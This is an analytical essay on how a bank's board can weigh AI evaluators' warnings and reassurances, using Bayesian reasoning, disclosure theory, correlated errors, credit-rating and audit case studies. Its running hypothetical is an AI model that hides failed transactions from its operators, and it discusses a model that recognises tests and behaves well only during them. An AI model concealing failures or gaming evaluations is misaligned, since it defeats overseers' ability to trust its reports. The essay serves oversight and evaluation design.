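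The board has heard both a warning and a reassurance, so it can multiply the two likelihood ratios (8 × 0.71 ≈ 5.7), which gives an estimate of about 23%. This is valid only if the two sources are conditionally independent, meaning that their errors are unrelated once the truth is fixed. A developer that denies every outside warning, true or false, breaks this condition. Its denial would have a likelihood ratio of 1, and the estimate should stay at 30%. But a reassurance that came with complete logs from after the repair might deserve much more weight, since a developer whose repair had failed would find it hard to produce them.

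A real board will not know any of these numbers exactly, but it can find out which ones matter most. With a base rate of 1%, the nonprofit's warning would raise the estimate to only 7%, and with a base rate of 20%, to 67%. The false alarm rate matters almost as much as the base rate. If it were 5% instead of 10%, a warning would mean a 46% chance of danger. If the nonprofit kept its 10% false alarm rate but caught every dangerous model, a warning would mean only a 34% chance. Directors who have time for one question about an evaluator's record should therefore ask how often it has warned about models that turned out to be safe.

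### Statements against interest

The developer's admission raises the estimate more than the nonprofit's warning does, although the developer admits fewer than a third of the dangers and the nonprofit catches most of them. The developer loses sales by reporting a danger, so it very rarely reports one when the model is safe. This is why people give extra weight to statements against a speaker's interest.

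In *The value of biased information*, the political scientist Randall Calvert (1985) modelled how a rational leader should use imperfect advice. In *When biased advice is a good thing*, Myers (1998) applies the model to foreign policy and explains that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to harm in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot. For example, an official who has always supported an intervention and now opposes it has probably learned something serious.

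Calvert also concluded that a rational decision-maker should sometimes prefer advisers who share their leanings, even if biased advice is no easier to get and has no special value of its own. In the bank's case, suppose the board intends to buy the model unless its estimate of the danger passes 40%. The nonprofit's warning would raise the estimate only to 30%, so the board would still buy, but the developer's admission would raise it to 44% and stop the purchase. If the directors could hear from only one, the developer would be the more useful source, because only its report could change their decision.

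They could not rely on hearing an admission, however. Out of 50 dangerous models, the developer would describe 35 as safe.

The same reasoning applies to sources that tend to exaggerate danger. If a campaign group warns about 95% of dangerous models and 60% of safe ones, its warning has a likelihood ratio of only 1.6 and would raise the estimate from 5% to about 8%. But if this group examined the model and called it safe, the ratio would be 5% ÷ 40%, or one eighth. That would cancel the nonprofit's warning and return the estimate to 5%, as long as the two groups' errors were unrelated.

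A listener can misjudge whether a statement is against the speaker's interest. An AI company might benefit from calling its technology dangerous, since this makes the technology sound powerful, and it may hope for regulations that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. If the developer admitted danger in 15% of safe cases instead of 2%, its admission would raise the estimate only to about 10%. The directors should ask what the company stands to lose by making the statement. It could lose a lot by admitting that a product on sale hides failed transactions, but may lose nothing by saying that future AI could threaten humanity.

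### When silence is bad news

A developer may also say nothing about a danger. In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), the economist Paul Milgrom showed that buyers should sometimes assume the worst when a seller is silent. In his model, a salesman can reveal or hide each fact he knows about a product but cannot lie, and the buyer can tell when he is hiding something.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five developers each know how many failed transfers their model hides out of every 1,000. The true figures are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If nobody published, buyers would assume the average, 3, for every model, so the developers with figures of 1 and 2 would gain by publishing. Buyers would then expect an average of 4 from the rest, so the developer with a figure of 3 would publish too. The average of the remaining two would be 4.5, so the developer with a figure of 4 would also gain by publishing.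 Only the worst developer would have no reason to publish, and buyers could infer from its silence that its figure was 5.

Milgrom proves that the salesman ends up revealing everything relevant to the purchase. He credits Sanford Grossman, whose paper on warranties and disclosure also came out in 1981, with essentially the same argument.

He also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the facts. The salesman then presents the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst of those. A board could apply this to a system card that reports 20 good results. If the board knows the developer ran 50 tests of the same kind, it should assume the other 30 went no better than the worst of the published 20.

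A developer's silence is weaker evidence of bad news if it may have nothing to disclose. Grubb (2011), in *Developing a Reputation for Reticence*, notes that a sender with bad news can keep quiet and pass for one with no news. Suppose the developer publishes every clean result, hides every bad one, and has a perfectly accurate test. If there is a 90% chance that it ran the test, its silence should raise the board's estimate from 5% to about 34%. If the chance is 50%, the estimate should rise to about 10%, and if it is only 10%, to about 5.5%. The board should therefore ask the developer whether it ran the test. The developer knows whether it did, so a refusal to say is more suspicious than silence about the result.

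Disclosure may also do harm, because details of a test could help attackers or reveal trade secrets to competitors. If publishing made each of the five developers lose as much goodwill as one extra hidden transfer per 1,000 would, the developer with a figure of 3 would no longer gain by publishing. The expected figure for a silent developer would then be the average of 4, instead of the worst case of 5. A board can reduce this harm by offering to read the results in confidence. If the developer still refuses, the board should count its silence more heavily against it.

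Silence can even be good news. *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) models companies that risk lawsuits if they fail to disclose bad news. That risk also makes them disclose good news less often. An investor can take some comfort from hearing nothing when a company would almost certainly have to report a serious fault.

Milgrom's conclusion also depends on the salesman being unable to lie. If a developer can falsely claim a clean result with little fear of being caught, the claim is weaker evidence, and a company that stays silent may be more honest than one that reports a clean result.

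*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which one player could choose whether to share private information with another. The informed players shared good news and withheld bad news, and many of the others were not suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback. Boards rarely get such feedback, because they seldom learn what a supplier left out. A developer with a bad result can therefore do better by keeping quiet than Milgrom's model predicts.

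### When agreement adds evidence

Suppose a second evaluator also warns the bank about the model. If this evaluator is as accurate as the nonprofit and its errors are unrelated, the board can multiply the odds by 8 again, which raises the estimate from 30% to 77%. If it only repeated the nonprofit's report, the estimate should stay at 30%.

Goldman uses Bayes' rule to explain the difference. If X is the nonprofit's warning and Y is the second evaluator's, the likelihood ratio for the two together is:

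[P(X if dangerous) ÷ P(X if safe)] × [P(Y if X and dangerous) ÷ P(Y if X and safe)]

The first factor is the nonprofit's ratio of 8. The second is how often the second evaluator agrees with the nonprofit when the nonprofit is right, divided by how often it agrees when the nonprofit is wrong. If the second evaluator always repeats the nonprofit, this factor equals 1 and the second warning adds no evidence. The same is true if it repeats only 40% of the nonprofit's warnings but is just as likely to repeat a false one as a true one. Goldman calls such a source a non-discriminating reflector.

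He compares this to a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Their agreement is no reason to trust the guru more, however many followers there are. For the same reason, a small group of reliable experts who reached their views separately can outweigh a larger group who did not.

A second source can be useful even if it only checks the first one's work. Suppose a reviewer of the nonprofit's work endorses every correct warning and rejects half of the false ones. The reviewer's endorsement is evidence because the reviewer might have disagreed. It has a likelihood ratio of 100% ÷ 50% = 2 and raises the estimate from 30% to 46%.

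Two evaluators can agree often without copying each other. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett points out that two people who are each right five times out of six must give the same answer at least two thirds of the time, because both are usually right. A board that suspects copying should look at past cases where one evaluator was wrong and see whether the other made the same mistake.

The philosopher David Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, argues that Goldman's principle does not always hold, because people who repeat an expert's opinion may have good reasons for choosing that expert. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, an overview of the debate in Portuguese, describe his example of a weather forecaster. If sensible people who know the forecaster's record rely on the forecast, a newcomer has reason to trust it more. These people may be bad at forecasting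 the weather but good at judging forecasters, a skill Coady calls meta-expertise.

Alexandra (2014), in a review of Coady's *What to Believe Now*, finds the objection persuasive. Even if most climate scientists rely on a few colleagues for the evidence that humans are warming the planet, they are well placed to judge which colleagues are reliable, so their agreement is still a reason for a layperson to accept the conclusion.

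Barnett's account suggests that the dispute is smaller than it first seems. He imagines a student called Chad who copies Beth's answer in a logic exam, and he asks whether an observer could have predicted that their answers would match. If Chad copies Beth regardless of how good she is, the observer could have predicted the match, so Chad's answer adds no evidence. If Chad copies her only after judging her to be reliable, and the observer did not know his judgment, his answer reveals that he trusts her. Once the observer knows that, the copying adds nothing more, and the observer would have just as much evidence if Chad missed the exam.

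Coady is right that a follower's choice of whom to trust can be evidence, and Goldman is right that a board should not count the follower as a second test. Suppose a large insurer with its own technical staff investigates several evaluators and decides to rely on the nonprofit. The bank should then think better of the nonprofit and may raise the likelihood ratio it gives to the nonprofit's warnings, but only once. If the insurer passes on ten of those warnings over the following year, the bank learns no more than it would by reading them itself.

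Coady qualifies his defence of counting experts. He draws on economists' work on information cascades, in which people copy earlier choices instead of using what they know themselves. Many people can come to share a few early opinions this way, even if those opinions were wrong.

### How much several sources are worth

Many evaluators neither copy one another nor work completely independently. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of dependent sources provides as much information as some smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest version of their model, the effective number of sources is:

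n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of sources and r is the correlation between their errors, ranging from 0 (unrelated errors) to 1 (identical errors). Four evaluators with an error correlation of 0.6 count as 4 ÷ 2.8, or about 1.4, independent evaluators.

The formula comes from comparing the variances of two averages. Suppose each evaluator estimates how many failed transfers the model hides per 1,000, and each estimate has variance v, a measure of how widely estimates scatter around the truth. The average of m independent estimates has variance v ÷ m. The average of n correlated estimates has variance v(1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the effective number.

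| Correlation between errors | Four evaluators are worth | Ten evaluators are worth | Any number are worth at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If evaluators' errors have a correlation of 0.6, even a thousand evaluators would provide less information than two independent ones. A board that already has four such reports would therefore learn more from one equally precise evaluator whose errors were unrelated to theirs than from any number of additional correlated reports. That one evaluator would raise the effective number of independent reports from 1.4 to 2.4.

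This version assumes that the evaluators are right on average and equally precise, that their errors are normally distributed, and that every pair has the same correlation. Real evaluators will not fit these assumptions exactly. Without a record of past errors, a board cannot calculate r and may have to guess whether the correlation is low or high. The formula is still a useful correction to counting reports, since Clemen and Winkler found that the value of each extra source can fall very quickly when sources are dependent.

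The formula applies to numerical estimates, so it is only a rough guide to yes-or-no warnings. Suppose four evaluators all warn about the bank's model, each with a likelihood ratio of 8. If the board treated them as independent, it would multiply the four ratios together (8⁴ = 4,096) and conclude that the model was more than 99% likely to be dangerous. If it counted them as 1.4 sources, the combined ratio would be about 20 and the estimate would be about 51%.

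### Why AI assessors make the same mistakes

AI evaluators can make the same mistakes because they use the same tests. Barnett illustrates this with people who judge the sex of chickens. One person watches how a chicken moves its head, while millions of others watch how it struts. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. If the one person thinks a chicken is female and the millions think it is male, an onlooker should consider both sexes equally likely. The millions count as one source even if they have never met. Similarly, ten evaluators who run the same public test for concealment have little more evidence than one, though their agreement makes it less likely that the test was run wrongly.

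Evaluators may also all depend on information from the developer. If it gives them an early version of the model that differs from the one the bank will use, they may all be wrong about the bank's version, however carefully they work. The same could happen if they all rely on one inaccurate description of the model's safeguards. *Combining Overlapping Information* analyses how experts' opinions depend on one another when they share information. A board can ask each evaluator which facts came from the developer and which it established for itself.

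Evaluators can also make the same mistake because they share an AI tool. Several may use the same language model to judge from transcripts whether an AI agent was honest. If that model accepts a plausible excuse for a missing transfer, they will all miss the concealment. People who check a sample of the transcripts by hand may notice it, but only if the sample includes such a case.

AI evaluation is also a small professional community. Goldman observes that two experts in the same field have often been influenced by the same third person, even if they have never influenced each other. Evaluators who trained together may try to provoke a model in the same ways and overlook the same alternatives. Only evidence can show how close the social ties between AI evaluators are and whether those ties affect their findings.

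Shared errors affect reassurances as much as warnings. If four evaluators find nothing wrong, the model may be safe, or the evaluators may share a blind spot.

Keeping evaluators apart would not solve this. In *The Value of Independence between Experts*, Wright (2024) likens having ten identical experts decide separately to checking the same evidence ten times. Experts with different skills can sometimes do better by talking, because together they may rule out explanations that none of them could rule out alone. On this view, it matters that each expert thinks critically about what the others say instead of simply deferring to them. A bank might therefore learn more from a security engineer and a fraud investigator who argue with each other than from two machine-learning researchers who work separately.

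It may also help to choose a second evaluator who doubts the first. In *Opinions as Incentives*, Che and Kartik (2007) model a decision-maker choosing an adviser. An adviser who disagrees with the decision-maker has more reason to look for evidence but will reveal less of what they find. Che and Kartik conclude that it is still best to choose an adviser who disagrees at least somewhat. A minister could limit the withholding by requiring the sceptical evaluator to hand over all its results, including those that support the original warning.

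The bank can also run its own trial, in which the model attempts 600 transfers that are bound to fail because they use locked dummy accounts. If the nonprofit is right that a dangerous model would hide one failed transfer in 200, such a model would have only about a 5% chance of hiding none of the 600 failures (0.995^600 ≈ 0.05). A safe model that never hides a failure would certainly pass.

A clean result would therefore have a likelihood ratio of about one twentieth and would lower the board's estimate from 23% to about 1.5%. The bank would use its own systems and staff, so its errors should have little in common with the outside evaluators'. The trial could still mislead the board if the model behaves differently with dummy accounts than with real ones.

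## Are accredited assessors more accurate?

Officially recognised assessors tend to be steadier and easier to hold to account than rivals without that recognition, but the evidence that they are more accurate is mixed. Researchers have compared the two groups in some fields that have had recognised assessors for decades, and the most detailed comparison comes from credit ratings. Investors have much the same problem as the bank's board, because few can examine a borrower closely and most rely on somebody else's assessment.

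### Moody's and Egan-Jones

A credit rating agency grades borrowers by how likely they are to repay their debts. The grades run from AAA down to D, and bonds rated BBB− or better count as investment grade. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) recognises some agencies as Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations. Finance researchers call these agencies "certified", but the status is closer to accreditation because the SEC is recognising an assessor.

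The SEC's recognition of credit rating agencies is a loose form of accreditation. Until 2007 it had no clear requirements, and an agency's ratings only had to be widely used and known as reliable, as Berwart, Guidolin and Milidonis explain in *An Empirical Analysis of Changes in the Relative Timeliness* (2013). A 2006 law let the SEC police the agencies' records and conflicts of interest. It expressly denied the SEC any authority over their methods or the substance of their ratings, whereas an accreditor of laboratories would ask for evidence that the methods work.

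Beaver, Shakespeare and Soliman (2006), in *Differential properties in the ratings of certified versus non-certified bond-rating agencies*, compared Moody's, which was certified, with Egan-Jones, a small Pennsylvania agency that was not yet certified. Using data on Egan-Jones covering 1997 to 2002, they tested how closely each agency's ratings followed the stock and bond markets, and which agency changed its ratings first.

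LaPlante (2005), describing the results for Stanford's business school, reports that Egan-Jones followed both markets more closely and reflected good news much earlier than Moody's did. Moody's was better at reflecting bad news, explaining the yields of bonds below investment grade, and predicting which borrowers would default. An investor who trades on news would have preferred Egan-Jones, while one who mainly wanted to avoid defaults would have preferred Moody's.

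The findings on bad news are harder to interpret than this summary suggests. According to Berwart and colleagues, Egan-Jones led by up to six months on upgrades, but also by one to four months on downgrades. It could have reacted to bad news earlier and still reflected it less well, for instance if more of its downgrades were premature.

The comparison cannot isolate the effect of official recognition, because the two agencies differed in other ways. Companies paid Moody's to rate them, while investors paid Egan-Jones. The large agencies also received private information from the companies they rated, while Egan-Jones used public information.

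### Why recognition can make an assessor cautious

Laws and contracts attach consequences to recognised ratings. For every $100 in corporate bonds, a US insurer must hold $1.30 of capital against possible losses if the bonds are rated BBB−, and $4.60 if they are one grade lower (Fazeli 2020, *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*). Some investors must sell a bond as soon as it falls below investment grade.

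When regulations oblige people to act on an agency's ratings, a downgrade can harm a company even if it is wrong. Soliman told LaPlante that a downgrade could force a business into premature bankruptcy. Such an agency has good reason to wait until it is sure, and to avoid changes it might have to reverse. Before 2007, no regulation obliged anyone to act on an Egan-Jones rating, so the firm could change its ratings with less harm to others.

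Caution can also make a warning useless. Berwart and colleagues recount that Moody's still rated the investment bank Lehman Brothers A2, well inside investment grade, when Lehman announced its bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. Moody's had placed the rating under review five days earlier and cut it by ten grades on the day of the bankruptcy.

Accredited AI evaluators could come under the same pressure if a bad result automatically took a model off the market. Suppose, using invented figures, that such an evaluator warned about 50% of dangerous models and 2% of safe ones. Its warning would have a likelihood ratio of 25 and would raise the bank's estimate of the danger from 5% to 57%, compared with 30% after a warning from the nonprofit. If it tested the model and gave no warning, the estimate would fall to 2.6%, compared with 1.2% after a clean result from the nonprofit. An assessor's warnings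 therefore deserve more weight, and its clean results less, when it is cautious about giving warnings.

### Egan-Jones after recognition

The SEC recognised the rating agency Egan-Jones on 21 December 2007, so researchers could compare its ratings before and after. Bruno, Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2016), in *Does Regulatory Certification Affect the Information Content of Credit Ratings?*, found that its ratings remained timelier, and responded more evenly to good and bad news, than those of a recognised agency paid by the companies it rated. They conclude that an agency's source of income affects its ratings more than SEC recognition does. This counts against the idea that recognition alone makes an assessor cautious, although a downgrade from a small agency may have had milder consequences than one from Moody's.

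The older agencies had already become quicker. Berwart and colleagues studied ratings from July 1997 to December 2007 and found that Egan-Jones's downgrades helped to predict those of Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch both before and after June 2002, but that only after that date did the three agencies' downgrades also help to predict Egan-Jones's. The change may have been a response to pressure from Congress and the SEC after Enron and WorldCom collapsed.

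Competition from Egan-Jones may also have helped. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality*, found that S&P's ratings of a company became more responsive to credit risk after Egan-Jones began to rate it. According to *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure*, managers also voluntarily published more bad news once Egan-Jones covered their firm, while coverage by S&P had no such effect. An outside assessor can thus help people who never read its reports, because it gives official sources and companies a reason to be more candid.

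Later comparisons have not clearly shown which agencies are more accurate. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, found that S&P was more accurate than Egan-Jones, but that Fitch was either as accurate as Egan-Jones or less accurate. In other tests, Egan-Jones's ratings predicted default better than S&P's. Qin and Zhou also found that Egan-Jones updated its ratings more often and was more likely to reverse them. A reversal may mean that the first change was a false alarm, so Egan-Jones's faster updates probably led to more false alarms.

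Egan-Jones did worse with borrowers that were hard to observe. *When do differences in credit rating methodologies matter?* compares it with S&P, whose analysts can question a borrower's managers, and finds that Egan-Jones's ratings became less accurate, less informative and less timely as uncertainty about borrowers increased. Private access can also expose fraud. HKUST's *When credit ratings predict fraud* (2025) describes how rating agencies saw trouble at the Italian food company Parmalat that many analysts with less access had missed. AI monitors, who rely on public information as Egan-Jones does, may have a similar weakness.

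Official status also gave investors a new reason to want lenient ratings, since a better rating from Egan-Jones could now reduce the capital an insurer had to hold. Fazeli examined corporate bonds from 2013 to 2015 and found that Egan-Jones tended to give better ratings to bonds with higher yields, which usually indicate more risk, after allowing for many other differences between the bonds. The pattern was strongest near the boundary of investment grade and did not appear in Moody's ratings. The paper is a draft and shows only an association, and Egan-Jones may have had sound reasons for some of these ratings. Still, official recognition can make an assessor more lenient or more cautious, depending on who benefits from its conclusions.

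The SEC has acted against Egan-Jones twice. In July 2008, Egan-Jones applied for recognition in two further fields and stated that it had rated issuers of asset-backed and government securities since 1995. It had published no such ratings, according to the SEC's *Egan-Jones and Founder Sean Egan Agree to 18-Month Bars* (2013). The SEC approved the application in December 2008 and did not bring charges until 2012. Under the settlement, Egan-Jones lost its official status in those two fields for at least 18 months but kept it for corporate ratings. It was the first agency to have its status removed, according to *Egan-Jones becomes first rating agency to be barred by SEC*.

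In the second case, a client wanted a rating for a property deal by 5 p.m. on 31 July 2019. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Egan-Jones Ratings Company and Sean Egan* (2022), a senior analyst declined to vote because essential information was missing. Egan, the firm's founder and sole owner, took over as chair of the rating committee, another analyst replaced her, and the two approved a BBB+ rating at 5:21 p.m. The client complained that the rating was too low but sent no evidence. Egan had an analyst develop a new rating tool. Twelve days after the first decision, he and a third analyst raised the rating to A−, although the analyst who presented the case had again recommended BBB+.

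The SEC also found that one client had provided 13.9% of the agency's revenue in 2017, above the legal limit of 10%, and that Egan-Jones kept rating that client's deals. Egan and the agency settled both cases without admitting or denying the findings. The cases show that an agency with a good record as an outsider can acquire conflicts of interest, though neither shows that Egan-Jones's corporate ratings were inaccurate.

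Egan-Jones has since moved further from the ratings it became known for. Stenlund (2026), in *Kreditvärdering växer snabbt under boomen*, reports that the agency issued more than 3,200 ratings of private deals in 2025 with about 25 analysts. That is about one rating per analyst every two working days. Egan defends the business, calling the agency the Tesla of credit ratings. A study of the whole private-credit market found that ratings systematically understate risk, according to The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* (2026). An investor should not assume that the agency's record with public companies before 2007 applies to private loans today.

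### Hospitals and laboratories

American hospitals offer a much larger sample. To qualify to treat patients in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, a hospital can either get accreditation from an independent body, such as the Joint Commission, or have a state agency inspect it. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, *BMJ*, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies had reviewed. It used the records of about 4.2 million patients aged 65 or over who had been admitted with any of 15 common medical conditions or for any of six kinds of surgery.

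| Outcome | Accredited hospitals | State-reviewed hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical patients | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgical patients | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical patients | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Patients' overall rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Lam and colleagues did not regard the difference in deaths among medical patients as statistically significant. The small difference in these patients' readmissions was significant, as was patients' slight preference for state-reviewed hospitals. Hospitals chose their own form of review, so other differences between the two groups could explain any of these results. The study also cannot show that inspection is useless, because every hospital in it had undergone some form of official review. But it gives patients little reason to prefer an accredited hospital to a state-inspected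 one.

Proficiency tests allow a more direct check of laboratories, since the organiser knows the right answer, but a laboratory usually knows when it is taking one. In *Crisis in Drug Testing* (1985), Hansen, Caudill and Boone described how US government researchers disguised test samples as ordinary patients' urine and sent them to 13 laboratories that served methadone clinics. Some laboratories found every sample that contained cocaine, and at least one missed them all. Hansen and colleagues concluded that laboratories took more care with samples they knew were tests.

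The study is old and did not compare accredited laboratories with unaccredited ones. It is relevant because accreditors use proficiency results as evidence of competence, and good results in an announced test may overstate the quality of daily work. An accreditor of AI evaluators could reduce this problem by sending them models with hidden faults that it already knows about, as if they were ordinary commissions.

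### The Volkswagen case

A carmaker needed approval from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it could sell a new model in the United States. In the main emissions test, the car ran on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed pattern of speeds while instruments analysed its exhaust. Carmakers did most of this testing themselves, and the EPA repeated some of it. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed, with nitrogen oxide emissions below the legal limit.

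The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, paid a small team at West Virginia University to study how clean diesel cars were on the road. The team, which had no part in approving the cars, fitted portable instruments to three of them and drove them in ordinary traffic. In *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues reported that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens passed when they were tested on rollers at a government laboratory in California.

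The team reported this discrepancy without claiming to know the cause. The California Air Resources Board, the state's regulator, then investigated. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars to update their software. The regulator tested repaired cars in 2015 and found that emissions were still too high. The regulator and the EPA refused to approve the next year's diesel models until the company explained why. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its software detected the official test and fully ran the emissions controls only during it. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

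The official instruments measured the exhaust correctly, so a better-run laboratory would have got the same result. A Volkswagen with this software would pass the laboratory test whether or not it was clean on the road, so a pass had a likelihood ratio of about 1 and was no evidence of the car's emissions on the road. The bank would have the same problem with an AI model that could tell a test from real work.

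Three cars are a small sample, but officials had good reasons to take the result seriously. The excess was far too large for ordinary measurement error. The team had run the same Volkswagens on the official test, which made it unlikely that the cars were broken. It had also published the BMW's good result. Most importantly, the regulator could repeat the work. The outsiders found the problem, but the company explained it only when pressed by an official body that could withhold approval.

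### What accreditation secures

Accreditation can ensure there is a record of how an assessor reached a result, because the accreditor checks written methods, raw records and the handling of complaints. A laboratory's measurements must also be traceable, meaning that an unbroken chain of calibrations links its instruments to a recognised reference. The laboratory must belong to an organisation that is legally responsible for its work, and inspection bodies must also have insurance or reserves to cover their liabilities.

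These requirements are valuable when something goes wrong. SEC recognition imposes some similar duties, and in the Egan-Jones case investigators could work out who had sat on each committee, what the analyst had recommended and when the votes took place. The rating agency's rules required clients who disputed a rating to support their objections in writing, so the SEC could show that the agency had ignored its rules. If an unaccredited AI evaluator softened a finding after a developer complained, an outsider might have no rule to compare its conduct with and no right to see the emails.

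Accreditation and a long record do not make an assessor accurate on a new kind of question. S&P and Moody's had decades of experience with ordinary corporate bonds when they began to rate complex securities built from home loans. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) recounts that both later settled with the US government over inflated ratings of these securities, which had contributed to the financial crisis. The agencies argued that they had misrated only these products, and had done so because the products were complex. Even if that is true, the agencies' status and long record with other bonds did not protect investors who bought the new products.

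An accredited laboratory could tell the bank's board that a model hid two failures in 500 standard transfers, and that another competent laboratory should get a similar figure. This would be better evidence than an undocumented test with the same result. But accreditation for that test would not show whether the model hides more failures during unsupervised overnight runs. An unaccredited evaluator that had watched such runs might know more about this.

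### Outsiders who were right

People remember the West Virginia team because it was right. Suppose, with invented figures, that outsiders contradict official assessors 100 times and are right in 20 of those cases. The 20 become scandals, with court cases and books, and almost everyone forgets the other 80. Someone who knew only the famous cases would think outsiders are always right when they disagree with officials, rather than one time in five. People remember official assessors for their mistakes, because thousands of correct approvals attract no attention but a single failure like the Volkswagen case does.

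Beaver made a similar point to LaPlante about Enron and WorldCom. He said that it is easy to argue afterwards that an agency should have spotted a problem earlier, but that this is no way to judge its overall effectiveness. The study he wrote with Shakespeare and Soliman avoids part of this problem by comparing the two agencies' ratings in general, including those of companies that never failed. Some of it remains because they chose Egan-Jones as a credible agency without official status, so its results are weak evidence about less credible ones.

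Assessors also choose which evidence of their own accuracy to present. Egan-Jones' *Federal Reserve & Academic Studies*, a page on the agency's website, lists five studies, all favourable. Its summary of Beaver and colleagues' work highlights how far ahead of its rivals the agency was but omits the finding that Moody's was better at predicting default.

A board could partly correct for this by listing every case in the past two years in which an evaluator contradicted a developer or a government institute, before checking how any of them turned out. Some will still be unresolved, and the board should count these separately instead of assuming the evaluator was right.

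## Do payment, access and publishing rights affect what evaluators report?

The same assessors can report different things when the terms of their work change. The clearest evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers and the regulator changed how some auditors got work and how they were paid and supervised. AI evaluators could face similar pressures under their agreements with developers.

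### The Gujarat experiment

The Gujarat High Court created the audit system in 1996 because state inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits. Factories likely to pollute heavily had to hire an outside auditor each year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollution, and sent a report to the factory and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

These auditors had official recognition, a form of accreditation. The regulator reassessed each four-person team every two years and required its members to have degrees in relevant subjects. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But the factories chose and paid the auditors, and hardly anyone checked their work. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone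 and colleagues (2013) report hearing from auditors and plants that an audit report could cost as little as $200 to $300. That was less than the cost of taking the measurements, so Duflo and colleagues infer that auditors often skipped some of them.

They ran a two-year experiment with the regulator, covering all 473 eligible plants in two heavily polluted regions. They picked about half the plants at random to follow new rules. The number was 233, according to 3ie, the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which supported the study. The other plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

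- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had assigned to it at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- An independent agency repeated some of each auditor's measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew there was a 20% chance of such a back-check but not when it would happen.
- From the start of the second year, auditors' pay depended on how accurate the back-checks showed them to be.

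The same agencies also made surprise visits to some plants under the old rules, which showed how honest ordinary audits were. In 29% of those audits, the auditor falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false figures were just under it. Under the new rules, the rate of such false reports was about 6%, a fall of 23 percentage points, or 80%.

Pollution also fell. A separate survey about six months after the last audit found that average pollution at the plants under the new rules had dropped by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. In practice the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so these plants faced the greatest risk from an honest audit.

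Some auditors worked under the old and new rules at the same time. The improvement remained when Duflo and colleagues compared each of these auditors' reports under the two sets of rules, so the new rules had not simply brought in more honest auditors.

A change of this size lets the regulator trust a clean report much more, even though the auditors have the same qualifications as before. Suppose that 60 out of every 100 readings are over the limit (an invented figure) and that auditors always report the other 40 correctly. Under the old rules, auditors would falsely report 29 of the 60 as clean, so only 40 of the 69 clean reports would be true, or 58%. Under the new rules, 40 of 46 would be true, or 87%.

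Duflo and colleagues introduced all four changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. False reports may have fallen because plants could no longer dismiss an auditor for a bad report, because auditors feared the back-checks, or because the higher fee gave auditors more to lose if the regulator struck them off. Some evidence suggests that pay for accuracy itself helped in the second year, but it does not come from a random comparison. An AI company that copied only the central pool could not count on an 80% fall in false reports.

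The results may also not apply to other industries, as Duflo and colleagues say. In Gujarat, a second technician could check the auditor's reading by measuring the same chimney soon afterwards. A second AI evaluator might get a different answer even if the first was right, because the developer had updated the model or the two tests measured slightly different things. Back-checks would therefore work best for narrow claims, such as how many failed transfers the bank's model hides.

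Gujarat's regulator kept at least part of the reform. 3ie reports that in January 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment of environmental auditors and checks on their accuracy.

### When access takes the place of a fee

Some of the best-known AI evaluators take no fees from developers. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that the nonprofit accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens (the units of text that a model processes, for which developers normally charge). METR therefore does not lose income when it criticises a developer, but it could lose access to the developer's next model. Auditors in Gujarat faced a similar risk under the old rules, because annoying a factory could lose them a client.

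Evaluators can test some models without the developer's permission. METR lists several assessments of DeepSeek and Qwen models with no company involvement. Anyone can download these models, so DeepSeek could not have stopped the work by withdrawing access. However, an evaluator who downloads a model learns little about how the developer trained it or what its staff do with unreleased versions.

A loss of independence weakens an evaluator's reassurances more than its warnings. Suppose the nonprofit in the bank's case is so worried about losing access that it turns half of its warnings, true and false alike, into reassurances. It previously warned about 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, so it would now warn about 40% and 5%. The likelihood ratio of a warning would still be 8, so a warning would still raise the board's estimate of the danger from 5% to 30%.

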